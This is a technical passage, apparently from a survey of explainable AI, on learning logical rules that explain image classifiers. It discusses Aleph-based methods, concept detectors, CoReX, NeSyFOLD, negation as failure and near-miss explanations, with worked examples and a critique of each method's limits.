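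The second half of the study added a row of five stones inside each grave. A grave was now from the iron age if three neighbouring stones increased in size. In the grave to be explained, the sizes were medium, smallest, smallest, small and largest, so the last three stones qualified it. Aleph learned two rules. With the stones numbered from S1 to S5, the one that applies to the grave is:

```
iron(Grave) :- outer(Grave, S1), next(S1, S2), next(S2, S3),
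               next(S3, S4), next(S4, S5),
               larger(S3, S4), larger(S3, S5).
```

The condition outer(Grave, S1) identifies S1 as the first stone, and larger(S3, S4) means that S4 is larger than S3. The rule requires the fourth and fifth stones to be larger than the third, but it doesn't compare them with each other. A row that ended with small, largest and medium stones would satisfy it without increasing in size. The other learned rule requires the second, third and fourth stones to increase in size. It exactly matches one of the rules that define the class, as Rabold points out, but it doesn't cover this grave, whose second and third stones are the same size. So only the faulty rule explains this grave. Rabold attributes the fault to an unlucky sample.

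None of these rules is recursive. The researchers defined the class with three separate rules, one each for sequences that start at the first, second and third stone, and Aleph's rules also name each stone in turn. A row of six stones would need a fourth rule.

### Photographs

Rabold also tried to explain classifications of photographs before he turned to swapping. His master's thesis, *Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, 2023), submitted in October 2018, used Inception V3, a network that distinguishes about 1,000 kinds of object and animal. The network recognised a goldfish in one photograph and a school bus in another, both with scores above 0.99.

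For most experiments, he made 200 copies of the photograph with random superpixels greyed out, and counted a copy as positive if the score for the class was at least 0.25. A program labelled each superpixel with its colour and worked out which superpixels were to the left of or above others. A person could use a web page to add labels such as "eye" or "striped" and relations such as "whiter".

Labels from a person made some of the rules easier to understand. For example, one of the eight goldfish rules was that the fish's eye had to be visible. Relations were rare. With these labels, the eight goldfish rules contained no relations, and the nine bus rules contained one. In another run, with 100 copies and no labels from a person, one of five goldfish rules required a chocolate-coloured patch with another patch to its left.

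The rule about the chocolate-coloured patch is more expressive in form than highlighting, as Rabold says, but it provides no evidence that the arrangement of the patches mattered to the network. The copies hide patches without moving them, so any two visible patches keep their original left-right order. The condition left_of therefore only requires both patches to be visible.

The rules' accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. With a person's labels, the goldfish rules agreed with the network on 189 of 200 copies. But the network still recognised a goldfish in 182 of them, so a rule that accepted every copy would have scored almost as well. The learned rules identified only 7 of the 18 copies in which the network no longer recognised a goldfish. The bus rules did better, identifying 16 of 24.

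The low threshold partly explains the imbalance. Rabold considered raising it to get more negative examples, but a higher threshold can also reject copies that the network still puts in the class. Any method that turns graded scores into positive and negative examples involves this choice. A copy with a score of 0.7 would be positive in the thesis and negative in the 2019 experiments.

### The limits of swapping

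Swapping the patches would have tested whether their arrangement mattered, but this is much harder in a photograph. Blocks in a grid have the same size and shape, and the background is plain, so a swap leaves no visible damage. The superpixels in a photograph have irregular outlines, so a fin moved to the place of an eye covers too much or too little, and it leaves a hole behind. If the score then falls, the cause may be this damage rather than the new arrangement. In his dissertation, Rabold calls the grid a major restriction and gives the holes as one reason the method does not suit every kind of image.

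Parts of a photograph can be swapped cleanly with enough work. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid made pictures of faces with their features in the wrong places. They started from photographs in which the outlines of the eyes, nose and mouth were already marked, cut the features out, painted over the gaps by hand with patches of skin, and placed features from a common pool at the empty positions. They used the pictures to train and test networks, not as variants for explaining a single classification, and few users would do this much work for one explanation.

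Even in a grid, k is hard to choose. If k is too small, the method may miss a part that matters. A larger k adds pairs to compare, from 3 for three parts to 45 for ten, and gives Aleph more facts from which to build a rule that fits the examples by chance. The selection of parts also depends on LIME, which can give both blocks a weight of zero under the rule "exactly one of the two", so LIME-Aleph could discard them before swapping any parts.

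Swapping parts cannot test some relations, whatever the value of k. The method can use any relation between two parts that a program can detect and reverse in the image, but swapping does not reverse a symmetric relation. Two blocks that touch still touch after they change places, so the method would have to move them apart to test whether touching matters.

Rabold's later work again compares an image with similar ones, as the graves study did. To explain why a network recognised a cat, he used values inside the network to select 20 similar cat pictures, and marked eyes, ears and whiskers in four of them. A program then located these features in the other pictures. This avoids damaged images, but it requires a collection of pictures and access to the network's internal values. It also loses the main advantage of swapping. Hardly any photograph of a cat shows the whiskers above the ears, and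 without such a picture the method can't test whether the network would still recognise a cat.

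## Learning rules for a whole classifier from concepts inside the network

Swapping the parts of one image works only if a program can move them without damaging the picture. To explain how a network treats a whole class, researchers can leave the photographs as they are and compare many of them, provided that something can find the noses, mouths or handles. A trained network may already represent such visual concepts in its inner layers. The Bamberg group's global methods use them in five steps:

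1. Find visual concepts in the network's inner layers.
2. Locate each concept in each image.
3. Compute relations between the locations, such as left_of.
4. Write the concepts and relations down as facts.
5. Have an ILP system learn rules that separate the images that the network puts in the class from the rest.

The last step uses the network's outputs rather than the true classes. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024), for example, explains a network that sorts photographs of faces into female and male. The network classified 215 test pictures as female, including 36 labelled male in the data set. All 215 served as positive examples, because the rules must also cover the network's mistakes.

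### Finding a nose inside a network

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid train a detector for each concept. At every position in an image, a convolutional layer gives one value per filter. The detector multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and reports the concept if the sum exceeds a threshold. For example, if a layer has three filters, the weights for "nose" are 0.5, −1 and 1, and the threshold is 1.5, then a position with the values 2, 0 and 1 gives a sum of 2, so the detector reports a nose. A position with the values 2, 1 and 1 gives a sum of 1, so it doesn't. The actual detectors sum over a window of neighbouring positions so that they can cover a whole nose. If such a simple calculation can find noses, the network must already have done most of the processing needed to recognise them.

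To learn the weights, the program needs masks that show which pixels belong to the concept. The researchers used 500 face pictures with masks for each concept, 48 of them for testing. Repeated training runs gave different weights, so they averaged 15 detectors per concept and layer, then chose the layer that worked best for each concept. The detections were still coarse. Their overlap with the target regions, divided by the total area covered by the two together, was only 0.23 to 0.35. This can still be good enough because the next step uses only the centre of each detection.

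To find that centre, the program keeps the largest connected patch (the two largest for eyes) and takes the midpoint of its width and height. It then applies a geometric definition to each pair of parts:

A is top_of B if A is higher than B and |x_A − x_B| ≤ 2 · |y_A − y_B|

For top_of, the horizontal distance may be at most twice the vertical distance. The definition of left_of is the same with the directions exchanged. A part 10 pixels above another and 15 pixels to its left is therefore both top_of and left_of it, while a part 10 pixels above and 25 pixels to the left is only left_of it.

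### Faces with their features rearranged

The researchers tested the method on their Picasso data set of face collages. Every picture contains two eyes, a nose and a mouth, which are in their normal places in the positive class and mixed up in the negative class. A list of the parts therefore cannot separate the classes. Traces of cutting and pasting should not separate them either, because both classes consist of collages. Three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, learned the task from 18,002 pictures and classified more than 99% of the test pictures correctly.

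The researchers selected 100 test pictures for Aleph, 50 from each class as the network had classified them. They chose those with scores closest to the decision threshold of 0.5, because these should show most precisely what changes the network's decision. However, the networks' scores were so often extreme that the selected scores still ranged from 0 to 1, which means the rules are based partly on clear cases.

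For VGG16, Aleph learned the following rule, shown here with descriptive variable names in place of single letters:

```
face(Image) :- contains(Image, Nose), isa(Nose, nose),
               contains(Image, Mouth), isa(Mouth, mouth),
               contains(Image, Part),
               top_of(Part, Nose), top_of(Nose, Mouth).
```

Under this rule, an image is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and something above the nose. The rule does not specify which part is above the nose, but Rabold and colleagues point out that only an eye is left.

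The rule ignores the second eye but appears to be exact for these pictures. If the mixed-up faces have the same four features in the same four places, there are 12 possible arrangements (four places for the nose times three for the mouth), and only the normal face fits the rule. The rule requires something above the nose and the mouth below it. The two upper places are side by side, so a nose in either has nothing above it, and a nose at the bottom has nothing below it. The nose must therefore be in the middle and the mouth at the bottom, with the eyes in the upper places. But since no picture has just one eye, the rule would be the same whether the network needs one eye or both.

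Aleph learned the same rule for ResNeXt-50 and a different one for AlexNet, and all the rules agreed with their networks on more than 99% of the test pictures. The AlexNet rule requires a part that is above both the nose and the mouth and also to the left of the nose. It probably rejects faces in which the nose and mouth have changed places, because left_of is false when the vertical distance between two parts is more than twice the horizontal distance. An eye is roughly diagonal from the normal place of the nose but much more steeply above the place of the mouth, so left_of can become false when the nose is moved there. Anyone who reads "left of" in its everyday sense would wrongly expect the rule to accept these faces, even though every part in it has the right name.

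### CoReX

A detector shows that a layer contains information about noses, but not that the network uses this information to choose the class. CoReX (Concept- and Relation-based Explainer), the system that Finzel and colleagues developed, therefore selects concepts by their relevance to the output. It uses concept relevance propagation, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes the score back through one chosen filter at a time:

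R_i = Σ_j [ a_i · w_ij / Σ_k (a_k · w_kj) ] · δ_jc · R_j

R_j is the relevance of unit j in the higher layer, a_i is the output of unit i in the layer below, and w_ij is the weight of the connection between them. The fraction is unit i's share of the total input to unit j. The factor δ_jc is 1 if j belongs to the chosen filter c, and 0 otherwise. Without this factor, the formula is ordinary relevance propagation.

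Suppose the score for "teapot" is 10 and only two filters in the last convolutional layer have any relevance, with values of 7 and 3. An ordinary heatmap combines both filters, so its values add up to 10. If the program chooses the first filter, the values add up to 7, and the heatmap shows only the parts of the image that contributed to the score through that filter.

CoReX treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as one concept. This is a strong assumption, because earlier research on Net2Vec, the method behind Rabold and colleagues' detectors, found that detecting a concept usually takes several filters together. For each image, CoReX then goes through these steps:

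1. It calculates the relevance of every filter and discards those below a threshold. The threshold is a quantile, meaning that a fixed share of the relevance values lies below it, so it adapts to each network and data set.
2. It draws a polygon around the region where each remaining concept is located.
3. It compares the polygons and records their relations. These include eight compass directions, closeness, touching, overlapping and lying within.
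4. It marks each concept as pos if it counts for the class and neg if it counts against it.

An ILP system, either Aleph or the newer Popper, learns rules from the resulting facts. Popper generates a rule, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to exclude other rules from the search.

A concept marked neg is present in the image and lowers the score, unlike a logically negated condition, which would require the concept to be absent. CoReX's list of predicates contains many relations but no predicate for absence.

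### Spout right of handle

For a network that distinguishes teapots from vases, Finzel and colleagues give this rule:

```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
```

An image shows a teapot if a spout is to the right of a handle and both count in favour of the class. Nobody can check this rule from the image alone, because whether a part counts in favour depends on the network's calculation.

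The rule covers only teapots whose spouts point to the right. In a mirror image of the same photograph, the spout is left of the handle, so the condition fails. Finzel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule describes a subgroup. One of Aleph's rules of the same form, "concept 30 is right of concept 9", covers 52 of the 161 pictures that the network classified as teapots.

A second rule for spouts that point to the left would cover mirrored teapots, but it would also remove most of the relational content. Almost any two parts are to the left or right of each other, so the two rules together require little more than a spout and a handle. That is a conjunction, the one kind of message that Schmid conceded that highlighting can convey. The relation is similarly uninformative in "eyes above a smiling mouth", which Finzel and colleagues found in the largest group of test pictures covered by the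 rules for "female". In upright faces, the eyes are above the mouth in both women and men, so the concepts must be what separates them.

The threshold also leaves Aleph many filters to choose from, such as 498 of the 512 for teapots and vases. These form 123,753 pairs, and there were only 331 images, so some pairs could separate the classes by chance. Aleph's rules used 10 of these concepts. Popper's used 3 when it looked for concepts first and 370 when it looked for relations first. All of these rule sets agreed with the network on more than 99% of the images, so close agreement does not single out one explanation.

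On Picasso faces, CoReX produced much longer explanations than Rabold and colleagues' method. Its broadest rule for the training pictures covered 44 of the 257 that the network classified as faces, and the full set of rules referred to 44 filters. With Rabold and colleagues' method, a single rule covered nearly every face. The two studies trained their networks differently, but the way they define concepts probably explains much of the difference in length. A trained detector for "nose" combines evidence from many filters, while CoReX treats each filter separately, so Aleph may need separate rules for noses that activate different filters.

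The threshold can also exclude a visible part from the facts. The learned rules did not cover one teapot that the network recognised, because the spout was not among the most relevant concepts in that picture. Under the closed-world assumption, the program then treats the picture as having no spout. A missing fact in CoReX can mean that the part is absent, that the filter did not respond to it, or that the part had too little influence on the score.

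### Where the names come from

CoReX's rules initially contain only numbers, such as "concept 27 is above concept 311". Somebody or something has to replace the numbers with words.

With masks, a person first chooses a concept, such as noses, and the program then trains a detector for it. This prevents much of the guesswork but limits the explanation to concepts chosen in advance. Rabold and colleagues concede that their concepts may not match the features the network uses. They suggest starting from a much larger set of concepts, since ILP is good at leaving out irrelevant information.

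In CoReX, a person can name a filter after the fact. Concept relevance propagation finds the pictures in which the filter contributed most to the class and masks everything outside the relevant region. The person then looks for what the visible regions have in common. Starting with the most relevant filters saves effort, and filters that never appear in a rule don't need names.

*A Neural-Symbolic Approach for Explanation Generation Based on Sub-concept Detection* (Rabold, 2022) reduces the labelling further with SymMetric, the system that located eyes, ears and whiskers in cat pictures from four labelled examples. The user labels important patches in a few images with words of their choice. Each patch corresponds to a row of filter values, which the program treats as a point in space. It learns to stretch this space so that patches with the same label move closer together and those with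 different labels move apart. It then sorts the patches from all the images into as many clusters as the user has words, and gives each cluster the word whose labelled patches are closest. Aleph receives the resulting concepts and four spatial relations, but no negated conditions.

This procedure gives every cluster one of the user's words, even if none of them fits. If a network recognises cats partly by their collars and the user offers only "eye", "ear" and "whiskers", the procedure can give patches that show collars one of those three names.

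*Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (2024) argues that choosing the words by hand also invites confirmation bias. It instead uses concept induction, which resembles ILP. The program takes images that strongly activate a neuron as positive examples and images that barely activate it as negative ones. It then searches a large hierarchy of classes for a description that fits the positive images and not the negative ones. Because the hierarchy records that beds and sofas are both furniture, the program can choose "furniture" if the neuron responds to both. Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, attach an error margin to each name and also consider concepts to which several neurons contribute. A rule learner would still have to connect the names to the network's output classes.

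### How a wrong name makes a true rule false

The rule for "female" with the widest coverage was "concept 259 is above concept 496", which covered 169 of the 215 test pictures of faces that the network classified as female. These two concepts are probably what Finzel and colleagues describe as eyes and a smiling mouth. If so, the rule suggests that the network associates smiling with women, a bias that its developers would want to know about.

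But suppose that concept 496 responds to lipstick. The numbered rule still covers the same 169 pictures and agrees with the network just as often, because its conditions depend on the filter and not on the name. The English sentence, however, is now false, because it leaves out women who wear lipstick without smiling and wrongly includes smiling men without lipstick. Developers who trusted it might collect more pictures of smiling men, which might not reduce the network's reliance on lipstick.

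Fidelity scores cannot reveal this error because they are calculated without the names. Looking at the images that activate the filter most strongly may not reveal it either, if most of the women in them are both smiling and wearing lipstick. Checking a name therefore requires pictures in which smiling and lipstick occur separately. Dalal and colleagues' error margins would at least show that a name is uncertain.

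Even when a concept is named correctly, changing the explanation does not change the network. Finzel and colleagues found a small group of faces covered by a rule that used an artefact at the border of the image. They instructed Aleph not to use this concept, and it learned new rules that covered all the earlier pictures except one outlier. If the network had been relying on the artefact, it still was, even though the new rules left it out.

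### Rules from sets of objects

In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) also derive an explanation of a whole class from named parts, but without looking inside the network. They start with images in which people, or potentially a segmentation model, have already named and outlined every object. Their framework has a local and a global level.

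At the local level, a program blurs everything except a set of objects S. The set is sufficient if the class keeps at least 95% of its original score:

f(x_S) ≥ 0.95 · f(x)

Suppose that a photograph scores 10 for "bedroom" and that a set of objects is sufficient if it scores at least 9.5. If the bed alone scores 9.6, it is sufficient. If the wall and the lamp score 9.7 together but each scores less than 9.5 alone, they form another sufficient set. The local explanation is "bed, or wall and lamp". Testing every set would take too long, so the program adds one object at a time and continues only with the three highest-scoring sets that are not yet sufficient.

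To explain a whole class, the program collects these sets from all images that the network puts in the class. It chooses the set that explains the most images, removes those images and repeats, much as Aleph does with its rules. For "bedroom", the result included "bed" for 26% of the images, "wall and bed" for 25% and "wall" for 4%.

In ordinary logic, "bed, or wall and bed" means the same as "bed", but Vasu and colleagues keep both entries because the bed alone was not sufficient in the second group of images. The entry "wall" is a bigger problem, since kitchens and offices also have walls. To separate several classes, the researchers therefore use an ordered list in which the first matching entry decides. In their example, one entry assigns images with a window, a table and a chair to "dining room", and a later entry assigns those with a window, a sofa and a rug to "living room". Such lists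 matched the networks' decisions for about three quarters of the images in a collection of scenes, and for about half in a collection of objects divided into parts.

The entries list only which objects are present, so they cannot express relations or negation. A chair on a table and a chair beside a table give the same set. The order of the list adds some negation, because a later entry applies only to images that no earlier entry matches, but no entry can require an object to be absent. Vasu and colleagues justify this restriction by observing that a score typically rises as more of the objects become visible, but their results contain exceptions. For a vision transformer tested on scenes, the average score with only one of the sets visible was 1.029 times the original score, so blurring the other objects raised the score in at least some pictures. Those objects had counted against the class,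 which the entries cannot express.

Other researchers build the rules into the classifier, so no separate surrogate has to imitate it. *pix2rule* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2021) introduces a network layer that learns relations between objects together with rules about them. Removing weak connections and rounding the remaining weights turns the layer into readable rules. In *Concept-RuleNet* (2025), several AI agents extract visual concepts from images, combine related symbols into rules and check the symbols against the picture. The first step reduces the image to a set of concepts without recording their arrangement, so a relation has to be written into a symbol, such as "spout beside handle". An extension adds counterfactual symbols, which might provide a way to express negation.

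The rules in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) can include negated concepts. For each image, one small network selects the concepts that matter to a class, and another determines whether each concept appears in the rule as it is or negated. In the paper's example of a banana, "yellow" appears as it is and "round" is negated. Each condition concerns a single concept, so the rules can't express relations between objects, such as one lying to the left of another.

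## Negation: explaining by what is absent

In Schmid's wording, the peaceful person is "not holding a weapon (but a flower)". The brackets leave open whether the flower matters at all. At least four rules would put this photograph in the class, and they differ only on other pictures (1 means "peaceful"):

| Rule for "peaceful" | Flower only | Empty hands | Flower and weapon | Weapon only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
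| No weapon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower and no weapon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower or no weapon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Greying out the flower more or less turns the first picture into the second. Under "no weapon" and "flower or no weapon", the output stays at 1, so the flower gets a weight of zero. Under "flower" and "flower and no weapon", the output falls to 0 and the heatmap highlights the flower. The heatmap can't distinguish the two rules in either pair, because they differ only on pictures that contain a weapon, and greying out patches never adds one.

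To support Schmid's sentence, a researcher would have to add a weapon to the picture and see whether the decision changes. The flower has to stay in one hand while the weapon goes into the other. Replacing the flower with a gun would prove very little, since all four rules output 0 for a person who holds only a weapon. The output for the picture with both objects, together with the output for empty hands, identifies the rule. The researcher should also try a harmless object of the same size, such as an umbrella, because any pasted object may lower the score by making the picture look unnatural.

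### Regions that count against a class

Heatmaps can show evidence against a class, but only where the image contains something to colour. For example, painted flowers had negative relevance for "teapot" on the teapots that Finzel and colleagues studied. A heatmap cannot mark a missing weapon in this way, although the same connection in a network can make either the presence or the absence of a feature matter.

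Suppose the score for "peaceful" is the person detector's output minus twice the weapon detector's output. For the photograph with the flower, the detectors give 3 and 0, so the score is 3. Layer-wise relevance propagation attributes all of it to the person, as it would in a network that ignored weapons. For a photograph of an armed person, the detectors might give 3 and 1. The score is then 1, with 3 from the person and −2 from the weapon, and the weapon appears in blue.

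In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. To find such concepts, they compute the heatmap for a class on images from other classes. They tried this on a small network that separated images with a green pixel from images without one. On an image without a green pixel, the usual heatmap for the output "no green pixel" marked only the red and blue pixels. On an image with a green pixel, the heatmap for the same output marked that pixel as negative.

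So a heatmap can show that weapons count against "peaceful", but only if it is a heatmap of a different photograph that contains weapons. The viewer then has to combine two pictures to reach the conclusion that Schmid states directly in one sentence. Hesse and colleagues also warn that negative values can be noise and do not guarantee that the network has encoded an absence. Even an absence that the network has encoded may be uninformative. In the same small network, red pixels lowered the score for "green pixel", although the number of red and blue pixels did not help to separate the classes.

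*SCOUTER*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, builds evidence against a class into the classifier. It replaces the last layer of a network with a module with one slot per class. Each slot gives every position in the image a value between 0 and 1, and the total for the class is the sum of the image's features weighted by these values. In the negative version, the score is minus the total, so no score can exceed zero. The slot for the right class must respond to as little as possible, and every other slot must respond to something that rules its class out. If the totals for a handwritten 7 are 0.1 for "7", 4 for "1" and 5 for "2", the scores are −0.1, −4 and −5, so the classifier chooses "7".

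The positions with high values then serve as a negative explanation. In the paper's examples, the horizontal line of a 7 explains why it is not a 1, and the wattle of a hen explains why it is not a cock. On 100 classes of photographs, between 81% and 89% of the marked area lay within the box around the object, compared with at most 65% for the negative versions of six other methods. Accuracy with one common network was 79.5%, compared with 80.8% for the ordinary last layer. Training became unstable with more than 100 classes. Li and colleagues also tested the system on diagnosing glaucoma from eye images, because doctors need reasons to rule a disease out as well as to diagnose it.

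All of these reasons are visible in the image. The natural answer to "Why is this 7 not an 8?" is that it has no closed loops, but SCOUTER has to mark a stroke that is there.

### A rule with "not"

A rule can state an absence directly. The simplest version of the rule for the peaceful person is:

```
peaceful(Person) :- isa(Person, person), not armed(Person).
armed(Person)    :- holds(Person, Object), isa(Object, weapon).
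```

In plain English, the rule is that a person is peaceful if they are not armed, and armed if they hold a weapon. The rule doesn't require a flower, because that would exclude everyone with empty hands.

The separate definition of "armed" keeps the "not" from applying to the wrong thing. Suppose the first rule instead ended with "not holds(Person, Object), isa(Object, weapon)". Prolog checks conditions from left to right, so it would first check that the person holds nothing at all, which excludes the person with the flower, and then look for a weapon anywhere in the recorded facts. The rule would therefore accept only people with empty hands, and only if there was a weapon somewhere else.

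To decide whether "not armed" is true, the program tries to prove "armed" and counts it as false if the attempt fails. This procedure is negation as failure. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, define it for a set of rules and facts T and a statement A:

T models ¬A if T does not model A

For example, suppose the records show that person p1 holds object o1 and that o1 is a flower. The program finds no record that o1 is a weapon and no other object that p1 holds. It cannot prove "armed", so it treats "not armed" as true and concludes that p1 is peaceful. The step from "no proof" to "false" depends on the closed-world assumption that the records are complete. If a later record shows that p1 also holds a knife, the program must withdraw its conclusion. With rules that don't use "not", adding a fact never invalidates an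 earlier conclusion.

For images, the records come from a detector, and detectors miss some objects. Suppose a program examines photographs of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are armed, and its detector misses 20 of the 100 but never raises a false alarm. The program reports a weapon 80 times and "no weapon" 920 times, and 20 of the 920 "no weapon" statements (2.2%) are false. This error rate is low mainly because few of the people are armed. If 500 of them were armed and the detector still missed one in five, every report of a weapon would still be true, but "no weapon" would appear 600 times and be false 100 times (16.7%).

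A sentence that is false about a photograph may still correctly explain how the photograph was classified. If the classifier missed a knife, it may well have labeled the scene "peaceful" because it detected no weapon. "The classifier detected no weapon" would be a safer wording than "there is no weapon".

A true sentence explains why a program assigned a label to a picture, but it is not evidence that the person is peaceful. The person could have a gun under their coat or just outside the frame, and a cook with a knife may be no threat.

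### From "not" to "all"

Negation also allows a rule to cover every object of a kind. "Every blowhole is smaller than 0.5 mm" means the same as "there is no blowhole of 0.5 mm or more":

∀x (blowhole(x) → size(x) < 0.5)  ⇔  ¬∃x (blowhole(x) ∧ size(x) ≥ 0.5)

A Prolog program can search for one counterexample and accept the wheel rim if it finds none:

```
passes(Rim) :- isa(Rim, rim), not flawed(Rim).
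flawed(Rim) :- contains(Rim, Part), supporting(Part),
               on(Hole, Part), blowhole(Hole),
               size(Hole, Size), Size >= 0.5.
```

A rim with blowholes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 mm on its supporting parts passes, but adding a 0.6 mm blowhole there would make it fail. A large blowhole elsewhere on the rim makes no difference. Rabold notes that the position of a blowhole relative to another part can determine whether a factory keeps a component or scraps it.

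A rim without any blowholes also passes, as it should, but so does a rim in a photograph too dark for the detector to find any. "No weapon" has the same weakness, but it is more serious here because a single missed blowhole can make a statement about all of them false. A careful program would check that the image was readable before concluding anything from an empty list.

### Which absences deserve mention

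The photograph of the peaceful person also contains no elephant, no umbrella and no wheel rim. No explanation could list everything that is missing, so there must be some way to choose which absences to mention.

Which absences are relevant depends partly on the question being asked. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research in philosophy and psychology, reports that most authors in the area think every why-question asks why one thing happened rather than another, which they call the foil. The missing weapon is relevant to "Why peaceful rather than threatening?", while "Why peaceful rather than angry?" might call for a remark about the face instead. People often leave the foil unstated and are good at inferring it. For a classifier with two classes, the other class is the obvious foil, or contrast class, but with 1,000 classes someone has to choose one.

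A similar class usually makes a better contrast than a dissimilar one. Schmid points out that comparing a bottle with a mug helps people understand what a bottle is, while comparing it with a chair does not. Hesse and colleagues found a comparable effect in a network trained on photographs. Some units that responded to features of one dog breed, such as the Border Collie, were less active when features of a similar breed, such as the Leonberger, were present. They show only three such cases but report seeing the pattern across many units.

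*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) selects absent factors by their effect on the classifier's output. It uses two terms from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is a factor whose presence is minimally sufficient for the classification, and a pertinent negative is one whose absence is necessary for it. In the paper's medical example, the pertinent negatives are sputum and chills. Under this criterion, the absence of an elephant is not part of the explanation unless adding one would change the classifier's decision.

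Finding a pertinent negative means finding a small addition to the input that changes the output. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that this is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision.

The only images Dhurandhar and colleagues analysed were handwritten digits, where a black pixel means that there is no ink, so adding ink to a black area clearly adds something that was missing. As Hesse and colleagues object, black pixels in a photograph can be part of a cat or a tyre, so they do not stand for absence. Counterfactual methods that swap a patch between two photographs have a different problem, because each swap removes one thing and inserts another. When Hesse and colleagues applied such a method to their network for green pixels, it correctly identified the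 green pixel but did not show whether the network relied on its presence or absence. The same ambiguity arises when a gun replaces the flower.

### Near misses

Another way to choose an absence is to show an example that just fails to belong to the class. The computer scientist Patrick Winston introduced such near misses in 1970 to help programs learn concepts such as "arch". Rabold and colleagues use them to explain a rule that a program has already learned. One of their examples is:

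```
grandfather(A, B) :- male(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B).
```

Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is male and the parent of Tom, who is Kate's parent. The program GENME takes the rule behind this answer and replaces one condition with its opposite, such as "male" with "female". It then searches the recorded facts for a pair of people who satisfy the changed rule but are not grandfather and grandchild. It finds Jodie, Tom's mother, and the explanation is that Jodie is not Kate's grandfather because she is not male.

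GENME ranks near misses by the number of variables that stand for something new. Only A has changed in Jodie's case, so she is a near miss of degree 1. Of the 96 pairs of people who are not grandfather and grandchild, the program found 8 near misses, and only Jodie and Kate were a near miss of degree 1. The ranking matters more in a third set of examples, about computer files that a user could delete. There, 68 of 80 candidates counted as near misses, but only one for each file had degree 1.

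The user has to tell GENME which conditions are opposites. Rabold and colleagues argue that simple negation would be too vague because "not large" could mean small or medium. The user also decides whether to replace one condition or several at once. Inverting both parent relations, for example, leads from the grandfather to a grandson, a more distant miss.

The visual example is Winston's arch, in which two bricks support a wedge without touching each other. The nearest miss has the same three blocks, but the bricks touch. Comparing the two immediately shows that an arch needs a gap between the bricks, an absence that few people would think to list. Participants in a survey by Rabold and colleagues rated near misses as the most helpful kind of explanation for understanding what a concept excludes.

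The arches were described in hand-written facts, and no neural network classified them. GENME also cannot invent examples, so it can explain the peaceful person with a near miss only if the collection includes a similar picture with a weapon. Such a picture could also be used to test the classifier. If the classifier calls the armed person peaceful too, it cannot be following the rule "no weapon".

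### Default rules with exceptions

CoReX and SymMetric, the Bamberg systems that explain whole classes, give Aleph no negated conditions, so their rules cannot require that something be absent. A group at the University of Texas at Dallas uses a family of learning programs that produce rules with negated conditions, in the form of a default with exceptions.

Shakerin and Gupta (2018), in *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, illustrate the original program, FOLD, with flying animals. Tweety and Et are birds that fly, Polly is a penguin and so also a bird, and Kitty is a cat. FOLD starts with "everything flies" and adds the condition "bird", which excludes Kitty but not Polly. No further positive condition helps, so FOLD swaps the positive and negative examples and learns what is special about Polly. The result is:

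```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The name ab0 stands for "abnormal". Since FOLD calls itself to learn the exceptions, it can also learn exceptions to exceptions.

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, apply a later version of the program to image classifiers. They take the filters in the last convolutional layer and reduce each filter's response to an image to a single number, its overall strength. The filter counts as active if this number exceeds a threshold:

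θ = 0.6 · mean + 0.7 · standard deviation

The mean and the standard deviation are those of the filter's strength across the training images. The learning program receives a table with one row per image and one column per filter, and learns rules for the classes. Another program names the filters by comparing the regions where they respond with labelled objects. One of the paper's examples is:

```
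target(X, 'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
```

An image shows a bathroom if the bathtub filter is active, the bed filter is not, and a further exception does not apply. "Not bed" here means a weak response from the bed filter, not necessarily the absence of a bed. If the filter has a mean strength of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is 6 + 2.8 = 8.8. A small bed in the background that produces a strength of 8 therefore counts as no bed, while a strength of 9 counts as a bed even though it is below average.

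The choice of classes also explains why the explanations mention beds. The smallest experiment used only bathrooms and bedrooms, so the absence of a bed was good evidence for a bathroom. If the alternatives had been kitchens, offices and streets, the absence of a bed would hardly have been worth mentioning.

For bathrooms and bedrooms, the rules matched the network's answer on 93% of the images, using 28 conditions in total. ERIC, a rival system, reached 89% with 52 conditions. Training the network so that fewer filters responded to each class reduced the rules to 12 conditions, and agreement stayed at 93%. With ten kinds of scene, however, agreement fell to 46%, or 49% with this training. Padalkar and colleagues did not measure how much the negated conditions contributed to these results.

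NeSyFOLD's rules contain negation but no relations, since each condition concerns a single filter and the whole image. The condition "no weapon in the image" would exclude a visitor in front of a display of swords, whereas Schmid's sentence about the peaceful person excludes only someone who is holding a weapon. CoReX can use relations but not negation, so neither system could learn Schmid's rule.

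### What "not" means for a single neuron

In the rule for bathrooms, "not bed" helps to separate the classes because bathrooms rarely contain beds, but a bed may have no effect on the network's score for "bathroom". The same problem affects logical descriptions of individual neurons, where researchers have tested it.

In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas published a method that describes a neuron with a formula such as "dog and not snout". The method marks where in the images the neuron is active and searches for the combination of labelled concepts whose regions match best. As with the nose detectors, the score is the overlap divided by the combined area. Suppose a neuron is active at 100 positions and "dog" covers 160, including 90 of those 100. The score is 90/170, or 0.53. If 50 of the 70 dog positions where the neuron is inactive are snouts, "dog and not snout" covers 110 positions and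 the score rises to 90/120, or 0.75.

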